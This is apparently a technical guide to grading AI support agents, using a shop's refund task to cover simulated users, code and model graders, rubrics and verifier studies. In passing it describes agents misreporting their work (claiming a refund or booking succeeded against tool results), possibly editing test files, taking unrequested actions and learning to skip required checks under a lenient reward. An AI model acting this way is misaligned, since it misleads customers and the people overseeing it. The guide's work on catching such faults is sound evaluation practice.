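*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tried seven simulated users with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and the agent's average score over 375 tasks ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

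Rerunning a suite with the same simulated user seems to change the total much less. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, repeated its full evaluation three times with fresh simulated users. The standard deviation was 1.21 percentage points for one agent and 0.70 for another. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise but can't remove bias from the choice of simulator.

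*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias by having 451 people play the customer in 165 tau-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulators tended to be more cooperative and give more information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Prompting may not fix this easily. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings made some behavior more human but lowered the simulator's overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

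Simulated users can make a task harder or easier than it is with real people. Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people for 18 of the retail tasks. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on the hardest tasks, which it had never passed in simulation, but with 39.0% on tasks it had passed 60% of the time. It also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). A suite with one style of customer would miss that gap.

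Simulated users also make plain mistakes. Annotators for *τ²-Bench* found errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. The telecom customer operates a simulated phone through tools, which limits the mistakes it can make. At the retail rate, the shop's agent could fail about four of its 30 tasks in each round because of the simulated user's errors. Simulators may be improving, since *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later benchmark in the same family, found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations.

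Other mistakes barely affect the score. Jain and Sandhu found that the simulated user had broken its instructions in 24.4% of successful runs, most often by giving information before the agent asked. One model both wrote and applied the criteria, so 24.4% is an estimate. The agent's pass rate hardly changed, but its successful runs contained about one fewer tool call. If the shop's customer opens with a full name, email address and order number, the task no longer tests whether the agent asks for them.

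The shop can avoid these problems when the first message and the database contain everything the agent needs. Another option, from hamel.dev, is to replay the start of a real conversation and grade what the agent does next. This keeps the customer's words authentic, but the conversation can't adapt if the agent takes a different path. For the remaining tasks, the shop should fix the simulator's model and prompt, log their versions, and read the simulated customer's messages as well as the agent's. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

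Automated checks on the simulator cannot yet replace this. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, and none of four existing evaluation methods detected more than six. All four missed a simulated user that favored one agent, which would matter if the shop were choosing between two vendors. Their own method caught all ten, but they developed it after seeing what the others had missed.

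### Criteria that change during grading

The procedure so far assumes that the team can recognize a good run. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people partly work out what counts as good while they grade. The researchers watched nine practitioners use a tool that proposes criteria, asks for grades and builds graders to match. Most worked on a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

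The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two people began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier grades.

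This was a small study of short texts, not agents. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed the same pattern, with participants adding criteria for formatting and readability after they had seen outputs. It also questioned whether they were discovering what they value or just reacting to the outputs in front of them. Two later designs build on the idea but don't settle that question. The scoring tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) derives its criteria from examples, and *RubricCraft* (2026) names the tool from the 2024 study as its closest precedent.

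hamel.dev, whose author teaches with Shankar, concludes that a detailed rubric should wait until someone has read some runs. Its example is a support agent that correctly passes refunds to a human, as the policy requires. Only by reading the conversations might a team notice how frustrating customers find the process.

The shop can write down the required checks and the right amount in advance, because they come from its policy. The team should treat its criteria for a clear or considerate reply as provisional until it has read 20 or 30 runs.

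Drift is riskier when it loosens a rule. A grader who sees the agent skip the eligibility check in run after run may start to treat the check as optional, though that isn't the grader's decision. When a criterion changes, the team should give it a new version number, regrade the earlier runs and test it on runs that nobody used to write it. If the new wording gives sensible verdicts only on the runs that inspired it, the team has fitted the criterion to those runs.

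## Graders written as code

Code graders cover the criteria that the team could specify in advance. A check on the final state is the best place to start, because it accepts any route to the right result. Test suites and static analysis also examine what the agent produced. Checks on tool calls are for rules that an agent can break without affecting the result, and limits on steps or cost are mostly useful as warnings.

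### Checking the final state

A state check compares the environment after the run with what the task required, regardless of what the agent told the customer. In the kettle task, the refunds table should contain one new row, showing a $64 refund for the kettle in order A-5520.

A grader with loose conditions can pass a bad run. Sample code in Microsoft's *Define multi-agent success metrics* accepts a return if it has an authorization number, a shipping label and a refund greater than zero, so a refund of $1 or $640 would pass. Anthropic's sample refund task requires a refund marked "processed" and a refund call for no more than $100, so an agent that refunded the whole $89 order would meet both conditions. These are only illustrations, and a team that copies them should replace each threshold with the exact value for its task.

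Exact comparison can also reject correct results. The database gives each refund a new number and timestamp, so the grader should compare only the order, item and amount. Money is safest to compare in whole cents, while calculated results need a tolerance. Anthropic found a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

The grader must also check that nothing else changed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test of agents in business workflows such as retail returns and insurance claims. The test fails a run that creates a duplicate record or changes an unrelated one, even if the requested change is correct. The shop can do the same by listing the tables a run is allowed to change and comparing the whole database with the snapshot from before the run. The grader will then fail a run that puts a new address on another customer's account, even though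 nobody wrote a rule about addresses.

Some tasks have several acceptable end states. If the policy lets a customer choose between a card refund and store credit, the grader should accept whichever the customer chose. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents that help patients obtain care, such as a new walker. Its grader sorts the required end states into groups of alternatives, and a run must reach one from every group.

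State checks work outside databases too. Anthropic gives the example of OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer. Its scripts inspect files, application settings and on-screen elements. WebArena, which tests agents that use websites, checks the page the agent ended on. For tasks that change data, it also checks the backend, since a confirmation page doesn't prove that an order exists.

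### Tests and static analysis

If the agent writes code, the grader can run tests on it. Suppose the shop asks a coding agent to repair its eligibility function, which wrongly refuses customers on day 30. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the repair and must pass after it, such as one that checks that a customer on day 30 qualifies. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, such as one that checks that the function refuses a customer on day 31 and one that checks that it refuses a second refund for the same item. Without the pass-to-pass tests, the agent could succeed by making the function approve everyone. SWE-bench Verified requires a solution to pass both kinds of test.

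The team should run all the tests on the original code first. A fail-to-pass test that already passes can't show that the agent fixed anything, and a pass-to-pass test that already fails will probably fail every run. The harness should also restore the test files before the final check, in case the agent edited them.

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find faults that no test triggers. Anthropic's example for a task about a login vulnerability runs three such tools: ruff for style and common mistakes, mypy for type errors and bandit for security weaknesses. A team using them should count only the warnings that the agent introduced, because warnings already in the code would lower every agent's score. Anthropic adds that coding evaluations usually rely on unit tests and a model-graded rubric for code quality, with other graders only as needed.

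### Tool calls, arguments and limits

The refunds table can't show whether the agent verified the customer before paying, so the grader has to check the tool calls. *AI agent evaluation*, a guide from the tracing software company Langfuse, recommends using code for any question about them that a program can answer, such as whether the agent called a required tool or whether the arguments fit the tool's schema.

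Ready-made checks vary in how much of a tool call they examine. In AWS's evaluation service, the expected trajectory is a list of tool names, so looking up the wrong order still counts as a match. Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* can compare arguments, but the refund example in its documentation checks only the order number, and by default the check inspects only the first refund call. An agent could refund the wrong amount, or refund a second order afterward, and still pass, whereas a state check would catch both errors.

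Missing data can also lead to wrong grades. If a trace doesn't contain the arguments, Pydantic's check fails the run and gives the reason. A privacy setting that leaves arguments out of the traces would therefore make every run fail, however well the agent did. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation library, leaves a measurement unscored if its evidence is missing. That policy is better for the shop, which can then fix the recording and rerun the task.

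Frameworks also differ in how they handle steps and resource use. Pydantic offers pass-or-fail limits on tool calls and model requests. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of Google's toolkit for building agents, reports tool calls, model calls, tokens and time for every test case but doesn't use them to determine whether it passes. For the refund agent, reporting these numbers is usually enough. A limit of five calls would fail an agent that made one extra lookup to confirm a delivery date. A much higher limit, such as 30 calls, would still stop an agent stuck in a loop.

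### Comparing a run with a reference

Many frameworks can compare all of a run's tool calls with a reference list. For the kettle task, the reference could be the five calls from run one:

```
verify_identity → get_order → read_policy → check_eligibility → issue_refund
```

Suppose another good run makes these five calls in the same order, plus a harmless call to `track_parcel` before checking eligibility, to confirm the delivery date. The table below shows how this run fares under the comparisons in LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations*, which documents the `agentevals` package, and Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*.

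| Comparison | LangChain's name | Google Cloud's name | Six-call run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same calls, same order | `strict` | Exact match | Fail |
| Same calls, any order | `unordered` | None | Fail |
| Reference contained in the run, any order | `superset` | Any-order match | Pass |
| Reference contained in the run, same order | None | In-order match | Pass |
| Run contained in the reference | `subset` | None | Fail |
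| Precision: matched calls ÷ calls in the run | None | Precision | 5/6 |
| Recall: matched calls ÷ calls in the reference | None | Recall | 5/5 |

Matching modes with similar names can follow different rules. Google Cloud's "any-order" match allows extra tool calls, but LangChain's `unordered` mode doesn't. LangChain's `strict` mode also compares the sequence of messages, though not their wording. By default, `agentevals` treats two calls as equal only if they have the same arguments, but a team can loosen this for individual tools.

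Precision and recall depend on how the program pairs the run's calls with the reference calls. Google Cloud defines precision by counting how many of the run's calls "also appear in the reference trajectory". Taken literally, this definition counts a repeated refund as correct both times, so a run that paid the customer twice would have a precision of 6/6. If each reference call can match only one call in the run, as in AuditKIT, the precision is 5/6.

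Pairing calls one at a time can also reject a correct run. Suppose the reference requires two order lookups, one of any order and one of A-5520. The run looks up A-5520 and then an older order, A-4102. A greedy program might pair A-5520 with the "any order" entry and then find no match for A-4102, giving a recall of 1/2. Pairing A-4102 with "any order" and A-5520 with its own entry gives 2/2. Arora and colleagues found greedy pairing in `agentevals` and two other tools, so their own library searches for the pairing with the most matches.

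Better pairing still doesn't separate harmless differences from harmful ones. The next table compares five runs with the reference, matching each call at most once. The last column shows Pydantic's default score, which is the F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the longest series of calls that the run and the reference share in the same order.

| Difference from the reference | Right verdict | Same calls, any order | Reference contained, same order | Precision | Recall | Pydantic's score |
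|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also tracks the parcel | Pass | Fail | Pass | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0.91 |
| Issues the refund twice | Fail | Fail | Pass | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0.91 |
| Reads the policy before the order | Pass | Pass | Fail | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0.80 |
| Refunds before checking eligibility | Fail | Pass | Fail | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0.80 |
| Never checks eligibility | Fail | Fail | Fail | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.89 |

An agent that tracks a parcel gets the same result in every column as one that pays a customer twice. An agent that reads the policy early also gets the same results as one that pays before checking eligibility. Pydantic's score is higher for the agent that never checks eligibility than for the one that reads the policy early, even though reading it early isn't a mistake.

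Adding more references helps a little. AuditKIT accepts several valid routes and scores the run against the one that fits best. But the agent could make the three calls before the eligibility check in six orders, and any extra lookup creates more routes. Arora and colleagues also warn that choosing the best-fitting route after seeing the run makes the score optimistic, and that a good match doesn't mean the agent completed the task.

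### Which steps to require

Like Anthropic, *DynSTEER* (2026) objects that grading against a single reference path penalizes other valid routes. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, gives two examples. An agent can make independent lookups in any order, and it can ask a search tool for more or fewer results without doing anything wrong.

Others argue that the order of steps sometimes matters. LangChain suggests its `strict` mode when a policy lookup must come before an authorization, and ADK recommends exact matching when a small change in order or arguments could lead to a very different result. There is strong evidence that outcome checks miss broken rules. In a study by Vasudevan and colleagues, agents reached every required outcome in 921 runs but broke a procedural rule in 254 (28%) of them. In 164 of those 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's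 consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but each did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5% of runs.

The team can resolve much of this disagreement by separating duties from means. Opening the policy document is a means of learning the rule, so if the agent already knows the rule from its instructions, skipping the document harms neither the customer nor the shop. Checking eligibility is a duty because the shop wants it done before every refund, including correct ones. Anthropic's own sample task lists required tool calls without fixing their order, but the list doesn't include an eligibility check, so run three would pass unless another grader caught the missing check.

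LangChain's `strict` mode enforces the duty, but it also requires every other call to match the reference. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), requiring the full reference order flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that a narrower rule checker had passed. A better grader requires the few steps that policy mandates, forbids the harmful ones and leaves the rest to the agent. Vasudevan and colleagues do this by tying permissions and evidence to the actions that need them. An agent must have the patient's consent before it sends records to a clinic, but it can call the insurer and the supplier in either order. Their 47 simulated cases also include 76 rules against specific actions.

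The shop's grader could look like this in pseudocode:

```
grade(task, before, after, calls):

  # Final state
  new = refunds in after but not in before, as (order, item, cents)
  right_refund = (new == task.expected_refunds)
  nothing_else = (only refunds and ticket_notes changed)

  # Required steps
  checked = calls include a successful
            check_eligibility(task.order, task.item)
  guarded = true
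  for each issue_refund call r:
      earlier = successful calls before r
      if earlier lacks verify_identity(owner of r.order) -> verified
      or earlier lacks check_eligibility(r.order, r.item) -> eligible:
          guarded = false

  # Forbidden steps
  allowed = (calls include nothing in task.forbidden)

  passed = right_refund and nothing_else
           and checked and guarded and allowed
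  return passed, the result of each check, number of calls
```

For the kettle, `expected_refunds` contains one entry: order A-5520, the kettle, 6,400 cents. For the customer who writes on day 45, it is empty, and the `checked` condition ensures that the agent looked into the case before refusing. The eligibility result must be for the same item as the refund, or an agent could check the mugs and refund the kettle. The result must also be "eligible", so that an agent can't pass by making the call and ignoring the answer.

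Run one passes, run two fails `right_refund` because there is no new row, and run three fails both `checked` and `guarded`. The grader passes the runs that track the parcel or read the policy early, and fails those that pay twice or pay before checking. These seven runs are good tests for the grader, and the team should grade them again whenever it edits the grader's code.

The list of forbidden steps might include changing a customer's bank details or editing the policy. Langfuse suggests adding a rule, such as "must not call the payment tool twice," each time a run goes wrong in a new way. That rule would fail an agent that correctly refunds two separate items, so the shop should instead forbid refunding the same item twice.

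Someone still has to turn the policy into rules. In *PolicyGuide*, two of the researchers each listed the required steps and their order for a set of telecom tasks, using the policy and support manual, then compared their lists and settled the differences. A plain tool-calling agent both passed the outcome check and followed all the resulting rules in only 17.5% of 160 runs.

Too many rules would make the grader useless. In *Willful Disobedience*, 48 of 58 runs with a perfect tau2-bench score broke at least one procedural rule, but the violations included doing arithmetic without the calculator tool. If the shop required agents to follow every sentence of its instructions to pass, nearly all runs might fail, and the score would no longer distinguish a careless agent from one that correctly added $248 and $259 without the calculator.

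A single rule can also cause most of a drop in the score. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests agents on customer service in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Normally the software submits the final form once the customer has confirmed it. When GPT-5.4 had to submit the form itself, the share of runs that passed both the outcome and process checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Rescoring without the submission checks brought it back to 18.3%. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the agent had become much worse at everything, so the pseudocode returns the result of each check.

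The shop can use the same idea to enforce its most important rule. If the refund tool rejects any request without an eligibility result on file, no agent can issue a refund before checking eligibility. The test is then weaker evidence of whether the agent would have followed the rule on its own, but the restriction protects customers and the shop either way.

Code can check only part of a policy. In Yu and colleagues' main results, 466 of the 582 runs with the right outcome failed the process checks. Rules in code caught 137 of these, and only a model grader, which checked for faults such as misleading promises to the customer, caught the other 329. The model grader also makes mistakes, but an expert who reviewed 120 runs used to develop it agreed with 95% of its failing verdicts. Vasudevan and colleagues kept their grader entirely in code, so they left out 134 rules of conduct that needed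 judgment. The pseudocode above has the same gap, since it would pass an agent that refunded $64 but told the customer to expect $89.

### Partial credit

A failed run may have come close. To record how close, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, divide a task into sub-goals and calculate:

progress = sub-goals achieved ÷ all sub-goals

A model can judge whether the agent achieved each sub-goal, but code can do this wherever the sub-goal can be checked from a tool call or a database row. A refund task might have five sub-goals: verify the customer, find the order, find the policy, confirm eligibility and issue the refund. If each counts equally, an agent that stops after verifying the customer scores 0.2, and one that completes everything except the refund scores 0.8.

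Runs two and three both score 0.8. Chong and colleagues also describe a pass mark below full completion, and if it were set at 0.8, both of these bad runs would pass.

Averaging partial-credit scores can be even more misleading. Suppose one agent never issues the refund and scores 0.8 in all ten of its runs. Another completes the task in seven runs but gives up immediately in the other three, scoring 0. The first agent averages 0.8 and the second 0.7, so the agent that never completes the task ranks higher.

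Even with equal weights, the score depends on how finely the team divides the work. If the team splits "verify the customer" into asking for an email address, asking for an order number and calling the verification tool, the task has seven sub-goals instead of five. An agent that does everything except issue the refund then scores 6/7 (0.86) instead of 4/5 (0.80) for the same work.

Adding speed to the score creates another problem, because a fast agent that fails can outscore a slower one that succeeds. One of Chong and colleagues' measures divides progress by the number of conversational turns the agent took. An agent that reaches 0.8 progress in four turns but never issues the refund scores 0.2, while one that finishes the task in eight turns scores 0.125.

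Weighted scores can also combine the route with the result. EnvFactory uses this reward to train its agents:

R = αR_traj + (1 − α)R_state − γP_length

R_traj measures how well the tool calls match a reference, R_state measures whether the final database is right, and P_length penalizes long runs. The constants α and γ set the weights. If α were 0.5 and R_traj were simply recall, run three would earn 0.9 before any length penalty. An agent trained on a reward like this would learn that it loses very little reward by skipping the eligibility check.

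*AgentLens* (2026) scores coding agents out of 100. It gives up to 35 points for visiting the right states and doing so in the right order, 35 for spreading the work over the early, middle and late parts of the run in the expected way, and 30 for steady forward progress. An agent could in principle earn 65 points without visiting any of the right states. The weights may suit the research they were chosen for, but a team can't tell from the total what the agent did well.

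Partial credit is therefore best kept for studying failed runs, and counts by sub-goal are more useful for this than an average score. If 12 of 15 failed runs stop at the eligibility check, the team knows which tool and which part of the prompt to examine first.

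## Writing the rubric and prompt for a model grader

An agent that refunds $64 could word a promise of $89 in many ways, so the shop has a model grader check the reply instead of matching its wording in code. The grader needs a rubric that defines "good support" in advance. Without one, it would have to interpret the phrase itself and might do so differently each time.

### From "good support" to criteria

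Anthropic's sample refund task divides good support into three statements: the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had looked up. Two people could still disagree about whether "sorry to hear that" counts as empathy, so Dubois and colleagues recommend detailed definitions, with examples that do and don't meet each criterion. They would keep all of this in the rubric and use the prompt only to explain how to apply it, so human graders can use the same rubric as the model.

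*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) adds two rules for the rubric as a whole. The criteria must cover everything that makes a response good, and no error may count against more than one of them. If the shop's rubric had one criterion for a truthful reply and another for the correct amount, an agent that wrote "$89" would fail both and lose as much as an agent that made two separate mistakes.

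Each criterion must also follow from the task, so the rubric shouldn't require an arrival date for the money until the agent's instructions do.

Here is a short rubric for the refund reply:

| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful: every statement about what the agent did, or what will happen to the money, agrees with the tool results | "I've refunded $64", and the refund tool confirmed $64 | "I've refunded $64", but no refund call succeeded |
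| Specific: the reply names the item and, for a refund, gives an amount | "I've refunded $64 for your kettle" | "I've taken care of your request" |
| Explained: a refusal gives the rule behind it (applies only if the agent refused) | "The kettle arrived 45 days ago, and our limit is 30" | "Unfortunately, this order isn't eligible" |
| Considerate: the reply acknowledges the problem and doesn't blame the customer | "I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked" | "Please check items when they arrive" |

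A reply that promises $89 fails on truthfulness but is still specific, because it names an amount. The run can pass only if the reply is truthful, while the other criteria earn points.

### Yes/no, graded and pairwise scores

This rubric takes yes/no answers. The shop could instead have the model rate from 1 to 5 how considerate a reply was, or show it two replies and ask which is better.

A rating scale needs a definition for every level, but even then models may use it differently from people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared model graders with human labels on samples from seven public benchmarks. On essays by language learners, 36.3% of human scores were 4 or 5, compared with at most 4.2% for any of the three language models tested. The models matched the human label on 14 to 30% of scores, while a single human rater matched the average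 of the others 51% of the time. The human raters may have followed conventions missing from the models' rubric, though the paper did not test this explanation.

Finer scales don't seem to help much. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found a modest gain in reliability from a 5-point scale and no consistent further gain from a 7-point one. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), human and model scores agreed most on a scale of 0 to 5 and least on 0 to 10.

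Pairwise comparison avoids having to define what a score of 4 means, but the order of the two answers can change the verdict. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested this by giving a small model (7 billion parameters) pairs containing a good answer and a damaged copy, then giving it the same pairs in reverse order. The model's verdict stayed the same for 63% of pairs in English and 48% in Swahili, though the test used only ten original answers per language. Pairwise comparison also can't show whether the better answer is good enough. If both answers report a refund that was never made, the more polite one may win.

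Yes/no scoring suits the shop best because each verdict leads directly to a decision and a person can check it quickly. A pairwise comparison can still help the team decide which of two versions has the better tone. The team should run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

### The grader's prompt

This prompt grades the truthfulness criterion:

```
You are grading a finished customer-support conversation.
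Do not continue it or answer the customer.

CRITERION
Truthful: every statement about what the agent did, or what will
happen to the money, agrees with the tool results.
[examples of pass and fail from the rubric]

START OF RECORD
[messages and tool results, with numbered lines]
END OF RECORD

The criterion is met only if every part of it is met.
Return JSON with these fields, in this order:
  explanation   how the evidence bears on the criterion
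  evidence      numbers of the lines you relied on
  verdict       "pass", "fail" or "unknown"
Use "unknown" if the record lacks the evidence you need.
```

The opening lines and the markers around the record address a mistake that Dubois and colleagues saw in their own grader. It was supposed to look for refusals in cybersecurity runs, but it sometimes continued the task instead. The instruction about meeting every part follows the prompts in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Without it, the grader might pass a reply that is honest about the refund but invents a date for the money to arrive.

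The explanation comes before the verdict so that the model works through the evidence before it decides. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of explaining first and of grading each criterion in a separate call. The model had to judge whether a response met a stated requirement. The table shows GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on requirements that the response met and its accuracy on those that it didn't.

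| | Verdict only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one call | 63.4% | 70.4% |
| One criterion per call | 75.5% | 82.2% |

A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B, improved from 61.0% to 77.4% with both changes. The correct answers came from a panel of models rather than people, but people agreed with 85% of a sample. The two changes also made the choice of grader matter less. When three models graded the same responses, their scores ranged from 55% to 80% with the simplest prompt and from 62% to 74% with both changes.

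Anthropic also recommends a separate grader for each dimension, and Chong and colleagues use a separate call for each sub-goal, repeat it several times and take the majority verdict. The extra calls cost money, and newer models may benefit less from them. Rao and Callison-Burch tested models from autumn 2026, most of which reason before they answer, and their main conclusions held whether the models graded one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once, which cost 18 to 45% less. Dubois and colleagues likewise expect a written explanation to help less if the model already reasons. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of graders for research agents, separate criteria and written reasoning helped in some settings but not others. The results were more mixed for grading the process, where the grader has to find evidence across a long run.

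Separate calls might also prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible evidence that models are more prone to this than trained people, though it treats the question as unresolved. The shop could start with one call for truthfulness and another for the remaining criteria, then use runs labeled by people to check whether four calls do better.

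According to Dubois and colleagues, graders sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, but do so less often when they have to cite a passage. Citing line numbers also lets a reviewer check the verdict without reading the whole run.

Anthropic suggests the "unknown" option to discourage guessing. If the log doesn't contain the refund tool's result, no grader can determine whether "I've refunded $64" is true. The harness should count "unknown" separately from pass and fail, and a person should review the run. The fixed JSON fields let a program read the verdict without searching the text for the word "pass", which could also appear in "this does not pass". If the shop changes the grader's model, it should retest the whole setup, because another model may apply the same rubric differently.

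### A full case: the Universal Verifier

The shop can use code to check the refund itself. That is often impossible when an agent works on other companies' websites, because the evaluator can't query their databases. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model grader that Microsoft Research built for this situation. The grader, called the Universal Verifier, receives the task, the agent's actions and final answer, and the screenshots from the run. A language model then writes a rubric for the task, gathers evidence from the screenshots and scores the run.

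#### Faults in the rubrics

Early versions of the verifier added criteria that the task didn't require. One task was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, which the user hadn't requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but without the added criteria it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. The verifier now limits its criteria to what the task requires.

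An agent could also lose points several times for a single mistake. One agent had to list the members of two bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, though Kirkpatrick is longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The improved rubric deducts points for choosing the wrong person but not for the lookup, which was reasonable given that choice. This makes the process score a better guide to what went wrong, though the task still fails because the final answer is wrong.

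Another fault came from using one model call to write the rubric and score the run. The call included the run, so the model wrote lenient criteria that matched the agent's behavior. The Universal Verifier writes the rubric from the task alone, before it receives the run. Shankar and colleagues found that people discover their criteria by reading outputs. A team can still do this with old runs and finalize the rubric before grading new ones.

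Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. One user asked for the price of a window seat on a direct flight, or to be told if there was no direct flight. The rubric gave 9 points for searching and checking availability and 4 for reporting the seat price. There were direct flights, so the agent was scored out of 13 and got 10. If there had been none, the verifier would have dropped the price criterion and scored the agent out of 9. The "explained" criterion in the refund rubric works the same way, since it applies only when the agent refuses.

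By the researchers' informal estimate, better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with people.

#### Process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives each run two scores. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ points available on applicable criteria

The outcome score is a yes/no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent can get a process score of 1 even though the outcome is a failure, for example if it does everything right, is stopped by a login wall, and reports the problem.

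The verifier separates failures the agent could control from those it couldn't, so that the process score is fair. The agent loses no points for a CAPTCHA, a sold-out product or a closed business, but it does lose points for choosing the wrong product, making a reasoning error, inventing information or giving up after one attempt. The shop can treat payment timeouts the same way, judging the agent only on how it responds to them.

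The shop still needs its code grader because neither score would reliably catch run three, where the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility. The run could pass on outcome because the customer has the money and would consider the task done. For a yes/no process verdict, Rosset and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.8, and run three would just reach that if its five sub-goals counted equally.

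#### Finding evidence and side effects

A long run may contain dozens of screenshots, and the one that reveals a mistake may come from the middle. The Universal Verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, then keeps the most relevant ones for each. If the task is to find a recommended face wash and buy it on Amazon, screenshots of magazine articles are relevant to the criterion about choosing the product, and screenshots of the checkout are relevant to the criterion about buying it. When two screenshots are equally relevant, the verifier ranks the later one higher because it is more likely to show the current state.

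The verifier scores the rubric once from the agent's actions alone and again with the screenshots. Differences between the scores can reveal invented claims. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page it had opened gave 2.8%. Scoring a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

A rubric can't list everything an agent might do wrong, so grading includes a separate check for unrequested actions with lasting effects. One agent, asked to compare shipping options for a car part, also added the part to the shopping cart. Checking the shop's state catches such actions at lower cost.

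#### Results

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older graders for web agents, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 runs that people had labeled. The table gives the results for outcome scores, including tests of the same grader with different models.

| Grader | Model | Kappa | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
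| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

A grader that rarely passes bad runs can still understate an agent's success rate if it fails many good ones. With GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier passed only 1% of bad runs but failed 32% of good ones. If an agent succeeded in 100 of 200 runs, the verifier would pass about 69 of the 200, giving a success rate of 34.5% instead of 50%.

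With a stronger model, the older graders, WebVoyager and WebJudge, passed far fewer bad runs but also failed many more good ones. WebVoyager's agreement with people rose, while WebJudge's fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Neither came close to the Universal Verifier, so the researchers credit its design rather than its model for its better performance.

The design explains much of the difference, since the Universal Verifier had a higher kappa than WebVoyager with either model. But the near-zero false pass rate also depended on the model, because with GPT-4o the verifier still passed 36% of bad runs. A less strict combination, in which GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics and GPT-5.1 scored the runs, was more accurate overall than the strictest one. Its kappa was 0.74, with a false pass rate of 12% and a false fail rate of 14%. A team might prefer that balance for comparing agents but not for approving refunds.

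The researchers also used these 140 runs to develop the verifier, so its results on new runs may be worse. On a second set of 106 runs, kappa was 0.39 against the labels people gave before seeing the verifier's verdict and 0.58 against the labels they gave afterward. The verifier failed 62% of the runs that people had initially passed.

The choice of grader can greatly change an agent's published score. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded on 90.6% of tasks according to the benchmark's own grader and 71.0% according to the Universal Verifier.

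### Rubrics learned from labeled runs

Writing the Universal Verifier's prompts took an expert three weeks, so a team may want a model to improve its rubric automatically. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried this on tau-bench customer-service runs, where a database check had already determined which runs succeeded. They started with a general rubric and had a small model grade 85 training runs in batches. They showed the model its mistakes and the correct results, and it proposed a revised rubric. They kept the version that did best on 26 other runs.

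The learned rubric had five criteria. The agent had to authenticate the customer, verify the order, fulfill the request with the customer's confirmation, use its tools without errors and communicate clearly. In one test run, a booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. The grader passed this run with the original rubric and failed it with the learned one.

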